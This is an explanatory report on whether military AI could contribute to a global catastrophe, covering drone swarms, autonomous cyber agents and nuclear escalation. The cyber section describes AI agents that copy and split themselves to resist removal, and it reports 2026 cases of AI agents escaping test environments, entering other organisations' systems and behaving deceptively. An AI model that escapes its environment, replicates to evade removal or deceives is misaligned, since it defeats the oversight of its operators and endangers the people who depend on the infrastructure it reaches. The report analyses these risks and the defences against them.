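# Military AI and the risk of global catastrophe

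## What is military AI, and what counts as a global catastrophe?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is any use of AI by armed forces, from scheduling fuel deliveries to choosing missile targets. A small body of research examines whether it could lead to a global catastrophe, an event that kills millions of people across the world. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) surveys the possible routes to catastrophe and concludes that AI may raise the risk of nuclear war. The political scientist James Johnson is concerned that AI may become the real commander of armed forces even though officers still sign the orders. Edward Geist, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argues that AI may serve to blind an enemy rather than to find it. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger argue that an advanced AI may arm itself,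 because military power would help it achieve almost any goal.

A machine that fails in a crisis and a machine that hunts submarines flawlessly are dangerous for different reasons. To compare these dangers, we need to know which machines are in use, how many deaths count as a catastrophe, and how a nuclear war might start.

### The layers of military AI

Armed forces use AI for many jobs, and the jobs differ greatly in how close they stand to the killing.

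Logistics is among the oldest military uses of AI. During the first Gulf War, the US military planned and scheduled its transport with a program called DART, and the Pentagon's research agency claimed that the program had repaid thirty years of investment in AI. China's armed forces now use AI to predict when equipment will break down so that units can repair it first, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *China's Military AI Logistics*. Lawrence (2026) reported in *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* that General Randall Reed, who heads US Transportation Command, wants AI to forecast demand and to randomise supply routes so that an enemy cannot predict them.

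In intelligence work, militaries use AI to sort the data that sensors collect. The leading American example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Maven takes in satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other data from more than 150 sources. Algorithms trained on millions of labelled images then detect and classify objects on the battlefield, putting yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones.

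Maven is also a decision-support system, meaning one that analyses information and proposes targets, plans or options to a human who formally decides. Once Maven has marked a target, its AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes a weapons platform and munition for the attack. The director of the US agency for satellite intelligence said the system could make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. A single officer approving them all would have 3.6 seconds for each. Pentagon officials told a conference that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war with Iran, about 340 a day, and that its number of users doubled within the year to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Palantir replies to critics that its software makes no decisions about lethal force and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving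 targets, according to tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, a Croatian report that draws on Reuters.

An autonomous weapon, or "killer robot" in the headlines, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Dozens of countries have for years defended their warships with automatic cannon that shoot down incoming missiles. Maas and colleagues note that by 2017 a survey had counted 49 deployed weapon systems able to find and engage targets without an operator. Israel's Harpy drone loiters over an area and attacks radars. A 2021 UN report suggested that a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, had attacked retreating soldiers in Libya fully autonomously. Such reports are hard to confirm because outsiders can seldom tell whether a drone was operating autonomously.

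In cyber operations, AI searches software and networks for weaknesses that defenders can repair and attackers can exploit. Autonomy is especially appealing in cyber operations and electronic warfare because an enemy may cut the link between a machine and its operator. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, makes this point in a 2025 study of how military AI affects the risk of nuclear escalation.

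Early-warning systems use satellites and radars to detect missile launches. The American systems detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, while human operators interpret the signals and assess the threat, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). In 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false tracks by estimating, from an object's speed, shape and altitude, whether it is likely to be a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon asked companies for software that would combine scattered sensor data into a constantly updated picture of threats from missiles and from space. The Pentagon's existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects", according to the request, which is quoted in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026).

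Killer robots are therefore one layer of six, though they attract both headlines and money. Of the $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy in the Pentagon's 2026 budget, $9.4 billion was for uncrewed aircraft and only $1.2 billion for supporting software, according to Tom's Hardware. But an uncrewed aircraft doesn't necessarily choose its own targets, and spending is a poor guide to danger. If a radar serves a nuclear force, a cheap program that misreads its echoes could matter more than a thousand drones. The layers also overlap. Maven began in intelligence and is now spreading to supply chains, readiness and budgeting, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley: Pentagon Finding More Uses for Maven*.

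US officials have begun to say "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to say AI (MeriTalk, *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI*), and the Pentagon's AI office is now called the Super Intelligence Office (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). This can be misleading, because research on catastrophic risk uses "superintelligence" more narrowly to mean a machine far beyond human ability.

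### How many deaths make a global catastrophe

There is no agreed threshold for how harmful an event must be to count as a global catastrophe. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an early and influential collection, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) wrote that an event with 10,000 deaths, such as a major earthquake, would be too small. One with 10 million deaths, or $10 trillion in economic losses, would qualify even if some region of the world escaped. They left the range between these figures vague. Baum (2009), in a review of the book, took the upper figures as the definition.

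Weapons produce cases in that range that are hard to classify, so Maas and colleagues set a firmer threshold. They require a global catastrophe to kill at least one million people and affect at least several regions of the world. The deaths may occur within minutes or over a few years, and may result from one event or several directly linked ones.

The choice of definition can determine whether a nuclear war counts as a global catastrophe. Suppose that two nuclear states fire a total of ten weapons at each other's cities and that each weapon kills 300,000 people, a reasonable figure given that a single modern weapon could kill hundreds of thousands. Three million people would die. If the states are in different parts of the world and the deaths span several regions, the war passes Maas and colleagues' threshold of one million deaths but falls well short of the 10 million threshold. If the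 states are neighbours, the war may fail Maas and colleagues' test too, because the deaths fall in one region.

A nuclear war fought with 100 bombs could become a global catastrophe if the smoke spread. The climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues have argued that 100 bombs on cities and industrial areas would cripple world agriculture, and one estimate is that such a war would put as many as two billion people at risk of starvation. Other scientists dispute the models. For the largest nuclear wars, the exact threshold doesn't matter. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the Soviet bloc and China alone.

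The lower threshold is easier to reach, so a finding that a weapon could not reach it carries more weight. A weapon that cannot plausibly kill one million people cannot plausibly kill 10 million either.

### Causing a catastrophe and contributing to one

A technology can be a catastrophic risk in its own right, as nuclear weapons are, if its use can kill enough people to count as a catastrophe. It can also make another catastrophe more likely or more severe without killing anyone itself. Baum cites the usual definition of risk as probability multiplied by magnitude, and a technology can affect either.

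A small change in the chance of nuclear war can add or prevent many expected deaths. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance is 1 per cent a year and a war would kill 100 million people, which gives one million expected deaths a year. A faulty warning program that raised the chance to 1.1 per cent would add 100,000 expected deaths a year, as many as a weapon that actually killed 100,000 people every year. A program that reduced false alarms and lowered the chance to 0.9 per cent would prevent as many expected deaths, and Agahi thinks AI could help operators tell real launches from false alarms.

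This is why Maas and colleagues call military AI a "contributor" in the title of their survey. They doubt that autonomous weapons alone could cause a catastrophe that meets the survey's threshold in the near term, and they see much greater potential for catastrophe in the interaction between AI and nuclear weapons.

### Four terms from nuclear strategy

Nuclear command and control is the system of sensors, communications, procedures and people that a state uses to detect an attack and to order, or prevent, the use of its nuclear weapons. In outline, satellites and radars report a possible launch, and analysts judge whether the report is true and what it means. Communication links carry their judgement to the leader who can order a strike, and carry any order to the crews of missiles, submarines and aircraft. The system must also stop anyone from firing without authority, so its designers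 have to make it reliable without making it easy to set off.

Countries differ in how much their nuclear and conventional military systems overlap. Britain keeps its nuclear weapons only at sea, and its nuclear command system supports no conventional operations. American early-warning satellites monitor for both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. SIPRI calls this overlap "entanglement", and it is one reason AI in a conventional war could have nuclear consequences.

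Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. States protect it largely by hiding their missiles on submarines at sea and on mobile launchers. A counterforce attack targets the enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities, and if completely successful, it removes the enemy's second-strike capability.

If a state has 100 warheads and an enemy's counterforce attack would destroy 90 of them, the remaining ten could still ruin ten cities, so the enemy has little reason to attack. If better tracking lets the enemy expect to destroy all 100, the threat of retaliation no longer deters it. The threatened state can work this out too, and in a crisis it has a reason to fire before it loses its weapons.

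Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear state has a strong reason to strike first, even in a crisis. It depends on states' beliefs as much as on their hardware. A state that wrongly thinks an enemy's AI can find its submarines may act as rashly as it would if the AI really could. Maas and colleagues therefore warn that AI systems could be destabilising before anyone deploys them.

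### Four routes of escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Maas and colleagues use Johnson's typology, which separates intentional escalation from three unintentional forms.

| Route | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | A state knowingly escalates because it expects to gain. | A government trusts its AI to track every enemy submarine and strikes first, expecting no retaliation. |
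| Inadvertent | A state acts on incorrect information. | A cyberattack disables a satellite that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, and the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. |
| Accidental | Human and machine failures combine to produce a nuclear strike that no properly informed leader chose. | A software fault and a confused crew together lead to a launch. |
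| Catalytic | A third party provokes a war between two others. | A terrorist group feeds false signals into one state's warning system, and that state attacks its rival. |

Most cases can be distinguished by whether a leader decided to act and whether the leader's information was true. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* recalls that a flock of geese was once mistaken for a Soviet nuclear bombing campaign during the Cold War. A president who believed the warning and retaliated would have escalated inadvertently, while a crew that fired without such an order would have escalated by accident.

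Usage varies. SIPRI distinguishes three kinds of escalation, none of them catalytic. It calls escalation "inadvertent" when a state did not foresee that its own action would lead to escalation, probably because the action crossed a rival's threshold. In the satellite example, SIPRI's definition fits the attacker, while the definition of Maas and colleagues fits the victim.

These distinctions matter because making one route to catastrophe less likely may make another more likely. More accurate sensors reduce inadvertent escalation by making false alarms less likely, but they also make a deliberate first strike more tempting when they are used to track an enemy's submarines.

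### Why the subject was neglected

Research on catastrophic risk grew out of the fear of nuclear weapons, but with few exceptions, Turchin and Denkenberger among them, researchers in the field did not take up military AI early. According to Maas and colleagues, those who worried about AI focused on artificial general intelligence, a future system that would equal or surpass humans in many or all domains, and usually imagined it being developed outside the armed forces. Others studied the history of military technology, including scientific megaprojects, secrecy and arms control, for lessons about governing future AI, but overlooked the AI that armed forces were already acquiring. The campaign against autonomous weapons also paid little attention to catastrophic risk. It focused mostly on whether such weapons broke humanitarian law or offended human dignity, and seldom considered how many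 people they could kill.

That has begun to change. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, the Global Challenges Foundation's latest survey of threats to humanity, includes a chapter on AI in military decision-making. In it, Garcia (2026) identifies the integration of AI into nuclear command and control as the most serious long-term risk.

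## Could military AI cause a global catastrophe without nuclear weapons?

The non-nuclear threats usually suggested are autonomous weapon swarms and cyber weapons that run without a human operator. Maas and colleagues doubted in 2023 that swarms could cause a global catastrophe. At the time, armed forces bought few attack drones, had no easy way to bring a huge swarm to its victims, and already owned deadlier weapons. Since then, Ukraine and Russia have begun to build drones by the million, and AI models have become able to break into well-protected test networks without help.

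### Swarms in the hands of terrorists and of states

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, popularised the fear of swarms with its "Slaughterbots" films of 2017 and 2021, in which cheap microdrones find people and kill them with small explosive charges. In the terrorist version, a group buys or builds a swarm, or takes over someone else's through a cyberattack. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that such attacks could eventually reach a catastrophic size because drones keep getting cheaper. Maas and colleagues think a terrorist group might cause mass casualties, but doubt it could do so on a global scale. They also think it would struggle to prepare so large an attack unnoticed.

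In the state version, a government builds the swarm for war. Some researchers think that even a small state could kill up to 100,000 people this way. Turchin and Denkenberger add that a command error could cause an autonomous army to kill on a catastrophic scale, though they expect swarms to cause widespread instability rather than a global catastrophe.

### What a swarm would cost

Maas and colleagues report an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, that a drone swarm attack inflicting 100,000 casualties could cost $40 million. Aguirre assumes that a small anti-personnel drone costs $100 and that half of the drones succeed, so the attack would take 200,000 drones, or $20 million. He doubles that sum to cover delivery.

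One million deaths, the threshold for a global catastrophe, would take ten times as much, or 2 million drones and $400 million. This assumes that every casualty dies, but "casualties" normally includes the wounded. If only one casualty in three died, the attacker would need 6 million drones and $1.2 billion. That is about an eighth of what the Pentagon budgeted for uncrewed aircraft in 2026, so the price alone wouldn't stop a large state.

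Nuclear weapons are cheaper still. The table uses the weapon prices that Maas and colleagues collected and assumes, as in the earlier example of a ten-weapon war, that each warhead kills 300,000 people. At that rate, four warheads would kill more than a million people.

| Weapon | What one million deaths would take | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drone swarm | 2 million drones and their delivery | $400 million |
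| American B61 bombs | Four bombs and one B-52H bomber | $62 million |
| American Minuteman III missiles | Two missiles with three warheads each | $97 million |
| North Korean warheads | Four warheads, without missiles | $72 million to $212 million |

On these figures, a swarm costs about two to six times as much as nuclear weapons for the same number of deaths. Maas and colleagues also found swarms less cost-effective than most weapons of mass destruction, "although not dramatically so". But a country starting from nothing would have to pay for plants to make fissile material before it could build a warhead. Swarms need no fissile material, so they are more accessible to states without nuclear weapons.

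### Production is no longer the obstacle

In 2023, the supply of drones looked like a serious limit on building a catastrophic swarm. Maas and colleagues cited a 2019 forecast by Janes, a defence information company, that buyers worldwide would acquire 2,000 attack drones and just over 80,000 surveillance drones in the following decade. The civilian market was much larger, at around five million drones in 2020. They noted that a catastrophic swarm could become feasible if the whole commercial supply chain switched to making weapons.

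The war in Ukraine has since led to military production on a larger scale than that civilian market. UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) quotes Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, as saying that Ukraine will make 8 to 9 million first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2026. These are small aircraft that a pilot steers through the drone's own camera, often straight into the target. In July, Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026) reported that President Zelensky put Ukraine's output of all drones at 10 million a year and its target at 20 million. Ukraine's defence ministry says it has received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). Ukrainian intelligence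 estimates that Russia plans to make 7.3 million FPV drones and 7.8 million warheads for various types of drones in 2026, according to РБК-Украина's *В этом году в Украине произвели 8-9 миллионов FPV-дронов* (2026).

Nearly all these numbers come from Ukraine, which has reasons to overstate both its own output and Russia's. But even if Ukraine makes only half as many FPV drones as Firsov thinks, its factories could still make the 2 million drones in Aguirre's calculation in about six months.

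Forecasts for 2027 are less certain. The European defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, passed on a Ukrainian forecast that Russia could use around 20 million drones that year, twice the estimate for 2026. The Ukrainian aviation expert Valeriy Romanenko called the figure "absolutely unrealistic", according to Fakti.bg's *Expert forecasts how many Russian attack drones will target Ukraine in 2027*. They may disagree because they are counting different types of drones. Romanenko expects at most about 100,000 jet-powered drones a year, and says FPV drones are much harder to count because workers assemble them at scattered warehouses.

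The United States is mostly a customer in these figures. Under Drone Dominance, a Pentagon programme to buy modern and affordable drones, it ordered another 1,320 FPV drones from a Ukrainian company. China supplies parts, including most of the components in Russia's Geran-5 jet drone, according to LB.ua's *Проблема швидкості комплектуючі з Китаю та підземні цехи* (2026), a Ukrainian report. New Chinese export rules cover some of the engines, electric motors and radio modules that drone makers use. Romanenko thinks the rules may reduce Russia's supplies but will not cut them off. Countries other than China that wanted millions of drones might therefore depend on China's willingness to export parts.

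### Autonomy and delivery still limit a swarm

Most FPV drones are flown to their targets by individual pilots, so they are not autonomous weapons. An attack by two million of them at once would need a vast number of pilots, or software good enough to replace those pilots.

That software is being developed piece by piece. Russia's Geran-4, first used in May 2026, can recognise and track a ground target on its own in the last part of its flight, according to LB.ua. By August, Russia was making about 3,000 Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones a month. In 2019, the Chinese company Ziyan was reportedly advertising a drone with a machine gun as fully autonomous. Britain has signed an agreement with Ukraine to develop AI drone swarms from battlefield data. Maas and colleagues describe an American experiment in which aircraft released a swarm of 103 drones, far fewer than a million. Recognising a building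 or a vehicle is also easier than finding people in a city.

Aguirre's assumption that half the drones succeed also looks too high for a battlefield. If half of Ukraine's FPV drones in 2026 each produced one casualty, Russia would suffer more than four million casualties in a year, several times the number of soldiers it has in Ukraine. Many drones are aimed at vehicles and equipment, and many miss or lose their signal. Soldiers have also adapted, and Firsov says that Russian assault groups, which had 30 to 50 men at the start of the war, now have two to four. Civilians caught by surprise would be easier targets than dispersed soldiers, and nobody knows what the success rate would be in the first hours of an attack on a city.

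Delivery is the hardest obstacle to overcome. A small battery-powered drone can fly a few tens of kilometres at most, so the attacker would have to bring 2 million of them close to their victims. Drones that can cross a country are larger and scarcer, and they cost more than $100 each. The Geran-4, for example, is 3.5 metres long, has a jet engine and flies 850 kilometres. Russia makes about 5,800 long-range Gerans a month, or 70,000 a year. However, *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) reports a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russia's drone order for 2026 exceeds 100,000.

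If Russia did receive 100,000 long-range drones, each would have to kill ten people on average to kill one million, counting the drones that were shot down. *Russia to Double Jet Drone Strikes to 50%* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that Ukraine said it downed 3,500 drones in May 2026 alone. Russia also has to stockpile drones for its largest attacks. It launches 150 to 200 a day while it builds up a stock, and then 600 to 1,000 in a day. A range of 850 kilometres would also confine most of the deaths to one part of the world.

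The same numbers make the terrorist scenario look unlikely. A group that acquired 20,000 working drones, one per cent of the catastrophic swarm, would cause 10,000 casualties at Aguirre's success rate. That would be among the worst terrorist attacks in history, but only a hundredth of the threshold for a global catastrophe. Romanenko's point about scattered assembly sites suggests that a smaller stockpile might escape notice. Taking over an army's drones by cyberattack would be harder than it sounds, because crews add the propellers and warheads to many FPV drones only just before launch, so a hacker couldn't launch those drones from storage.

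### Who would want to use one?

A state that can build millions of drones usually has other ways to kill on a large scale. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn thinks drone swarms could match the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but not most other major nuclear weapons. Maas and colleagues therefore expect armed forces to add swarms to their existing deterrents rather than replace those deterrents.

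This reasoning still holds for nuclear states, but less well for others. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and makes more FPV drones than Russia plans to. It uses them to watch a front line and stop assaults, and that purpose gives it no reason to attack cities on several continents. The argument is weakest for a government that wants to kill part of its own population, because a drone with the right software could pick out its victims, which a bomb could not do. Maas and colleagues mention mass repression and genocide as cases that need more research. A genocide within one country would fall outside their definition of a global catastrophe even if it killed a million people.

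According to Turchin, drone swarms could become a catastrophic risk only if drones became extremely cheap, perhaps less than $1 each, and defences against them lagged behind. Armed forces around the world would also have to accept swarms as a strategic weapon of attack, and more advanced technologies such as artificial general intelligence would have to be slow to arrive.

The price condition is much stricter than Aguirre's arithmetic requires for a million deaths, but it makes more sense for a war on whole populations. Attacking all eight billion people alive would take 16 billion drones if half succeeded, which would cost $1.6 trillion at $100 each or $16 billion at $1 each. Ukraine makes interceptor drones in large numbers and recently approved another high-speed model, according to UA.News, so defences have not simply fallen behind. But a city far from any war has little of this protection,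 and a surprise attack there might meet Turchin's condition on defences locally. No government is known to have adopted swarms as a means of destroying a rival's population. Even if all the conditions were met, Turchin doubts that drones could threaten human survival, though he thinks they could help bring down civilisation in a long world war.

Autonomous weapons could still contribute to a catastrophe in which other weapons do the damage. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written to advise donors, calls them a "threat multiplier" because they could speed up decisions, cause accidents and make war between great powers more likely.

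### Drones that carry something worse

So far each drone has carried a small explosive. Kallenborn and Bleek have suggested that swarms could deliver chemical, biological or radiological weapons instead. Maas and colleagues think such attacks might still be unlikely to reach a global scale, but say that much depends on which agent is used and that the research is very preliminary.

How much drones matter in such an attack depends on the agent. If the agent is a contagious disease, most deaths would come from its spread between people, and the swarm would have little effect on the final toll. An attacker using a chemical weapon would have to deliver it everywhere they intend to kill people, so delivery is again a problem. In both cases the difficult and dangerous step is obtaining the agent, which controls on drones would not address.

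Drones could also attack systems that many lives depend on. Armed groups have already used them against oil pipelines and airports in the Yemen conflict. Maas and colleagues consider attacks on nuclear power stations, shipping canals and internet connection points. They also consider attacks on any future scheme to cool the climate, since suddenly stopping it could let temperatures jump back. But such attacks don't seem to require autonomous weapons, and it is unclear whether the damage would kill a million people.

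### Cyber weapons that copy themselves

An attacker can also damage infrastructure through its computers. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that a state's AI agents could plan and carry out whole cyber operations on their own, and that this is a more credible route to catastrophe than killer robots.

Dubber and Lazar begin their argument with the limits of physical weapons. A robot that escapes its owner's control soon needs fuel, ammunition and repairs, so the harm from a single rogue machine is limited, like that from an industrial accident. Software needs none of these, and it can copy itself. Somebody can unplug an AI model that runs in only one data centre, but once copies are running in many countries, no single seizure or severed cable stops them all. The agent might also split itself among machines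 and store duplicates of each piece, so that it could replace any that defenders removed. Defenders would have to find every piece and could never be sure that they had finished. In the worst case, Dubber and Lazar write, eliminating the agent could mean rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

States have reasons to build such agents anyway. Dubber and Lazar expect military agents to be designed to attack electricity, fuel and water services, because threatening these can coerce an enemy. An agent could also serve as a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates if an attack kills a country's leaders or cuts it off from the network. That would appeal to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Fear of falling behind could push states to deploy agents before testing them properly. States might lose control of an agent after deploying it, or the agent might escape during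 development.

When Dubber and Lazar wrote, they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. AI tools could already help with each stage of a cyberattack, but they were weakest at deciding without human help how to reach the final objective. Dubber and Lazar thought the remaining work was mostly engineering. *AI in War and by the Military*, a literature review from Lazar's research group, MINT Lab, concludes from this that rules aimed only at training the most advanced models could miss the danger, since a state could assemble an agent from less advanced tools.

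Sceptics can object that AI is too brittle to work alone against an enemy who is trying to fool it. Dubber and Lazar reply that a computer network is easier to read than a battlefield, because machines exchange data in standard formats. Even without any ability to adapt, the worms WannaCry and NotPetya spread through networks around the world in 2017 and caused more than $14 billion in damage. Another objection is that a large AI model would give itself away while copying itself. Dubber and Lazar respond that thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of large organisations without being detected in time. They concede that a model spread over distant machines would run slowly and less reliably, and they expect the engineering to lag a few years behind current capability.

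The worms are a better precedent for economic damage than for mass death. The $14 billion in damage they caused is about one seven-hundredth of the $10 trillion in losses that Bostrom and Cirkovic would count as a global catastrophe. Dubber and Lazar also set a lower threshold than Maas and colleagues. They place the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed roughly 230,000 people, at the lower end of the catastrophic scale.

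### From a blackout to a million deaths

Dubber and Lazar name electricity, fuel and water as likely targets but do not work out how an attack would kill on a global scale. The agent would first have to get from office computers into the systems that control physical equipment, then stop that equipment over a wide area. The failure would have to outlast emergency generators and stores of fuel, water and food. Hospitals, water supply and food distribution would then have to fail together, while repair crews could not restore service and outside help did not arrive in time. A global catastrophe would require this to happen in several regions.

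If an attack cut off power and water to 100 million people, it would have to kill one in every hundred of them to cause one million deaths. Slightly fewer than that die from all causes in an ordinary year, so the attack would have to more than double the annual death toll. An outage of a few days would be very unlikely to do that, but one lasting months might if the affected countries could not get help.

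The length of the outage therefore matters more than the number of computers the agent enters. An agent that survived attempts to remove it could be deadly because it could prevent repairs from lasting. To address this problem, Dubber and Lazar propose that operators divide their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the others, and keep the means to run water and power systems by hand. A utility that can do this can restore supplies before removing every copy of the agent. But Dubber and Lazar say that cost and misplaced confidence in existing defences have kept many operators from taking such precautions.

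Some infrastructure operators are easy to attack even without advanced AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that the energy sector still runs old systems that were not designed to connect to the internet, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. The NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by hostile states.

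### What AI has done on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how far AI models can carry a cyberattack by themselves. In April 2026, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment. The following month, AISI reported that a newer version had become the first model to complete both of its simulations. That version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

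Those results bear directly on the step from office computers to physical equipment, but they came from simulations, not a defended power station. AISI said its simulations at the time had no active defenders or defensive tools and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms.

AISI then built a harder test called Zero Energy and published the results on 1 December 2026. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with strong security controls and no route in planted by the designers. The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, starting without login details or instructions on how to do it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.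 GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. This weakens the objection that AI is too brittle to work alone. The models also showed much of the ability that Dubber and Lazar found lacking in 2025, when they thought AI could assist at each stage of an attack but could not reliably direct a whole one.

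The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding. One security feature was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent updates. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first having to break in. The network was small and, unlike most company networks today, used no cloud services.

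According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI nevertheless regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because it believes the models can probably do more than it saw. Peter Haigh of the NCSC noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. But Haigh cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the test does not prove that AI can reliably defeat any well-protected organisation, and is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

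An independent test also found limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used real software and hardware rather than a simulated company. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the challenges in the "hard" category, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "elite". Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" threshold. A model meets that threshold if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

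Breaking into a network is only part of Dubber and Lazar's scenario. In Zero Energy, nobody tried to remove the models and AISI had disconnected the internet, so the test could not show whether an agent would spread to other networks or survive a determined effort to remove it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks whether models can copy themselves onto other computers, but in simplified tasks. Zero Energy also could not show how many people an attack could kill, because the goal was to obtain an administrator's credentials and no simulated water supply or hospital depended on the outcome.

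There is better evidence that agents can escape from tests. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that in 2026 AI agents from several companies left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems, and that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said some models had behaved deceptively on the open internet, and warned against relying on detection after the event. These incidents make Dubber and Lazar's fear of an escape during development much less speculative. However, none of the reported intrusions involved agents that spread around the world and resisted removal.

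Many of today's agents also depend on a model that runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can cut off access. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because anyone can download the model and run it themselves. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, since AISI has found that open models are four to six months behind the leading ones. Defenders will have the same models. The British government's first two trials of AI in defence have already helped to find and repair more than 1,000 weaknesses in its systems.

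For now, a cyber agent is more likely to cause a long and expensive emergency than a million deaths, unless it disrupts nuclear command systems.

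## How could AI make nuclear war more likely?

Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which AI could lead to nuclear war. A state could let AI launch nuclear weapons or choose their targets. AI could leave leaders less time to think, fail in a system that nuclear forces rely on, corrupt the information that leaders see, or help someone hack nuclear command. It could also make states doubt that their weapons would survive a first strike. In all six cases, nuclear weapons would cause the deaths, so the severity of the catastrophe depends on the war rather than on the AI.

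### How many people could die

Maas and colleagues report that American planners expected the 1955 plan of Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bomber force, to kill 60 million people in the Soviet Union and cause another 17 million casualties. The expected toll rose to 285 million in the 1962 plan. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on US nuclear planning before leaking the Pentagon Papers, later recalled projections of up to 600 million once planners included fallout in neutral and allied countries. Even the 60 million deaths expected in 1955 would be six times the stricter threshold for a global catastrophe, 10 million deaths.

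These plans did not account for the effect of nuclear war on the climate. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and several colleagues publicised the theory of nuclear winter. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years and harvests would fail. On one estimate, a war using 100 bombs would cut American and Chinese production of maize and wheat by about 20 to 40 per cent over the first five years. The world had 12,241 nuclear warheads in January 2025, according to NDTV's *AI For Nuclear Launch Decision Is "True Doomsday Scenario"*, so 100 bombs would be less than one per cent of the total. In 2022 a team led by the climate scientist Lili Xia estimated that famine could kill more than two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after a war between the United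 States and Russia.

Scientists mostly disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to cool the climate. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a regional war and found that most of the soot would stay low and wash out, with little effect on the climate. Alan Robock and other supporters of the nuclear winter theory replied that the simulated city contained too little flammable material. No one can settle the question by experiment. The answer matters most for a regional war, because if enough soot rose, famine would kill people far beyond the countries fighting. A full war between the United States and Russia would be a global catastrophe either way.

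### Giving the launch decision to a machine

A state could authorise an AI to launch nuclear weapons, or to choose targets and plan the attack once a leader has ordered it. The main danger is that a software fault could cause accidental escalation.

Few states seem interested in automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Some American commentators have called for an automated system of retaliation, but senior defence officials say that a human will always take part in the decision. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on technology and security, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that no serious proposal to let a computer decide on a nuclear launch has emerged.

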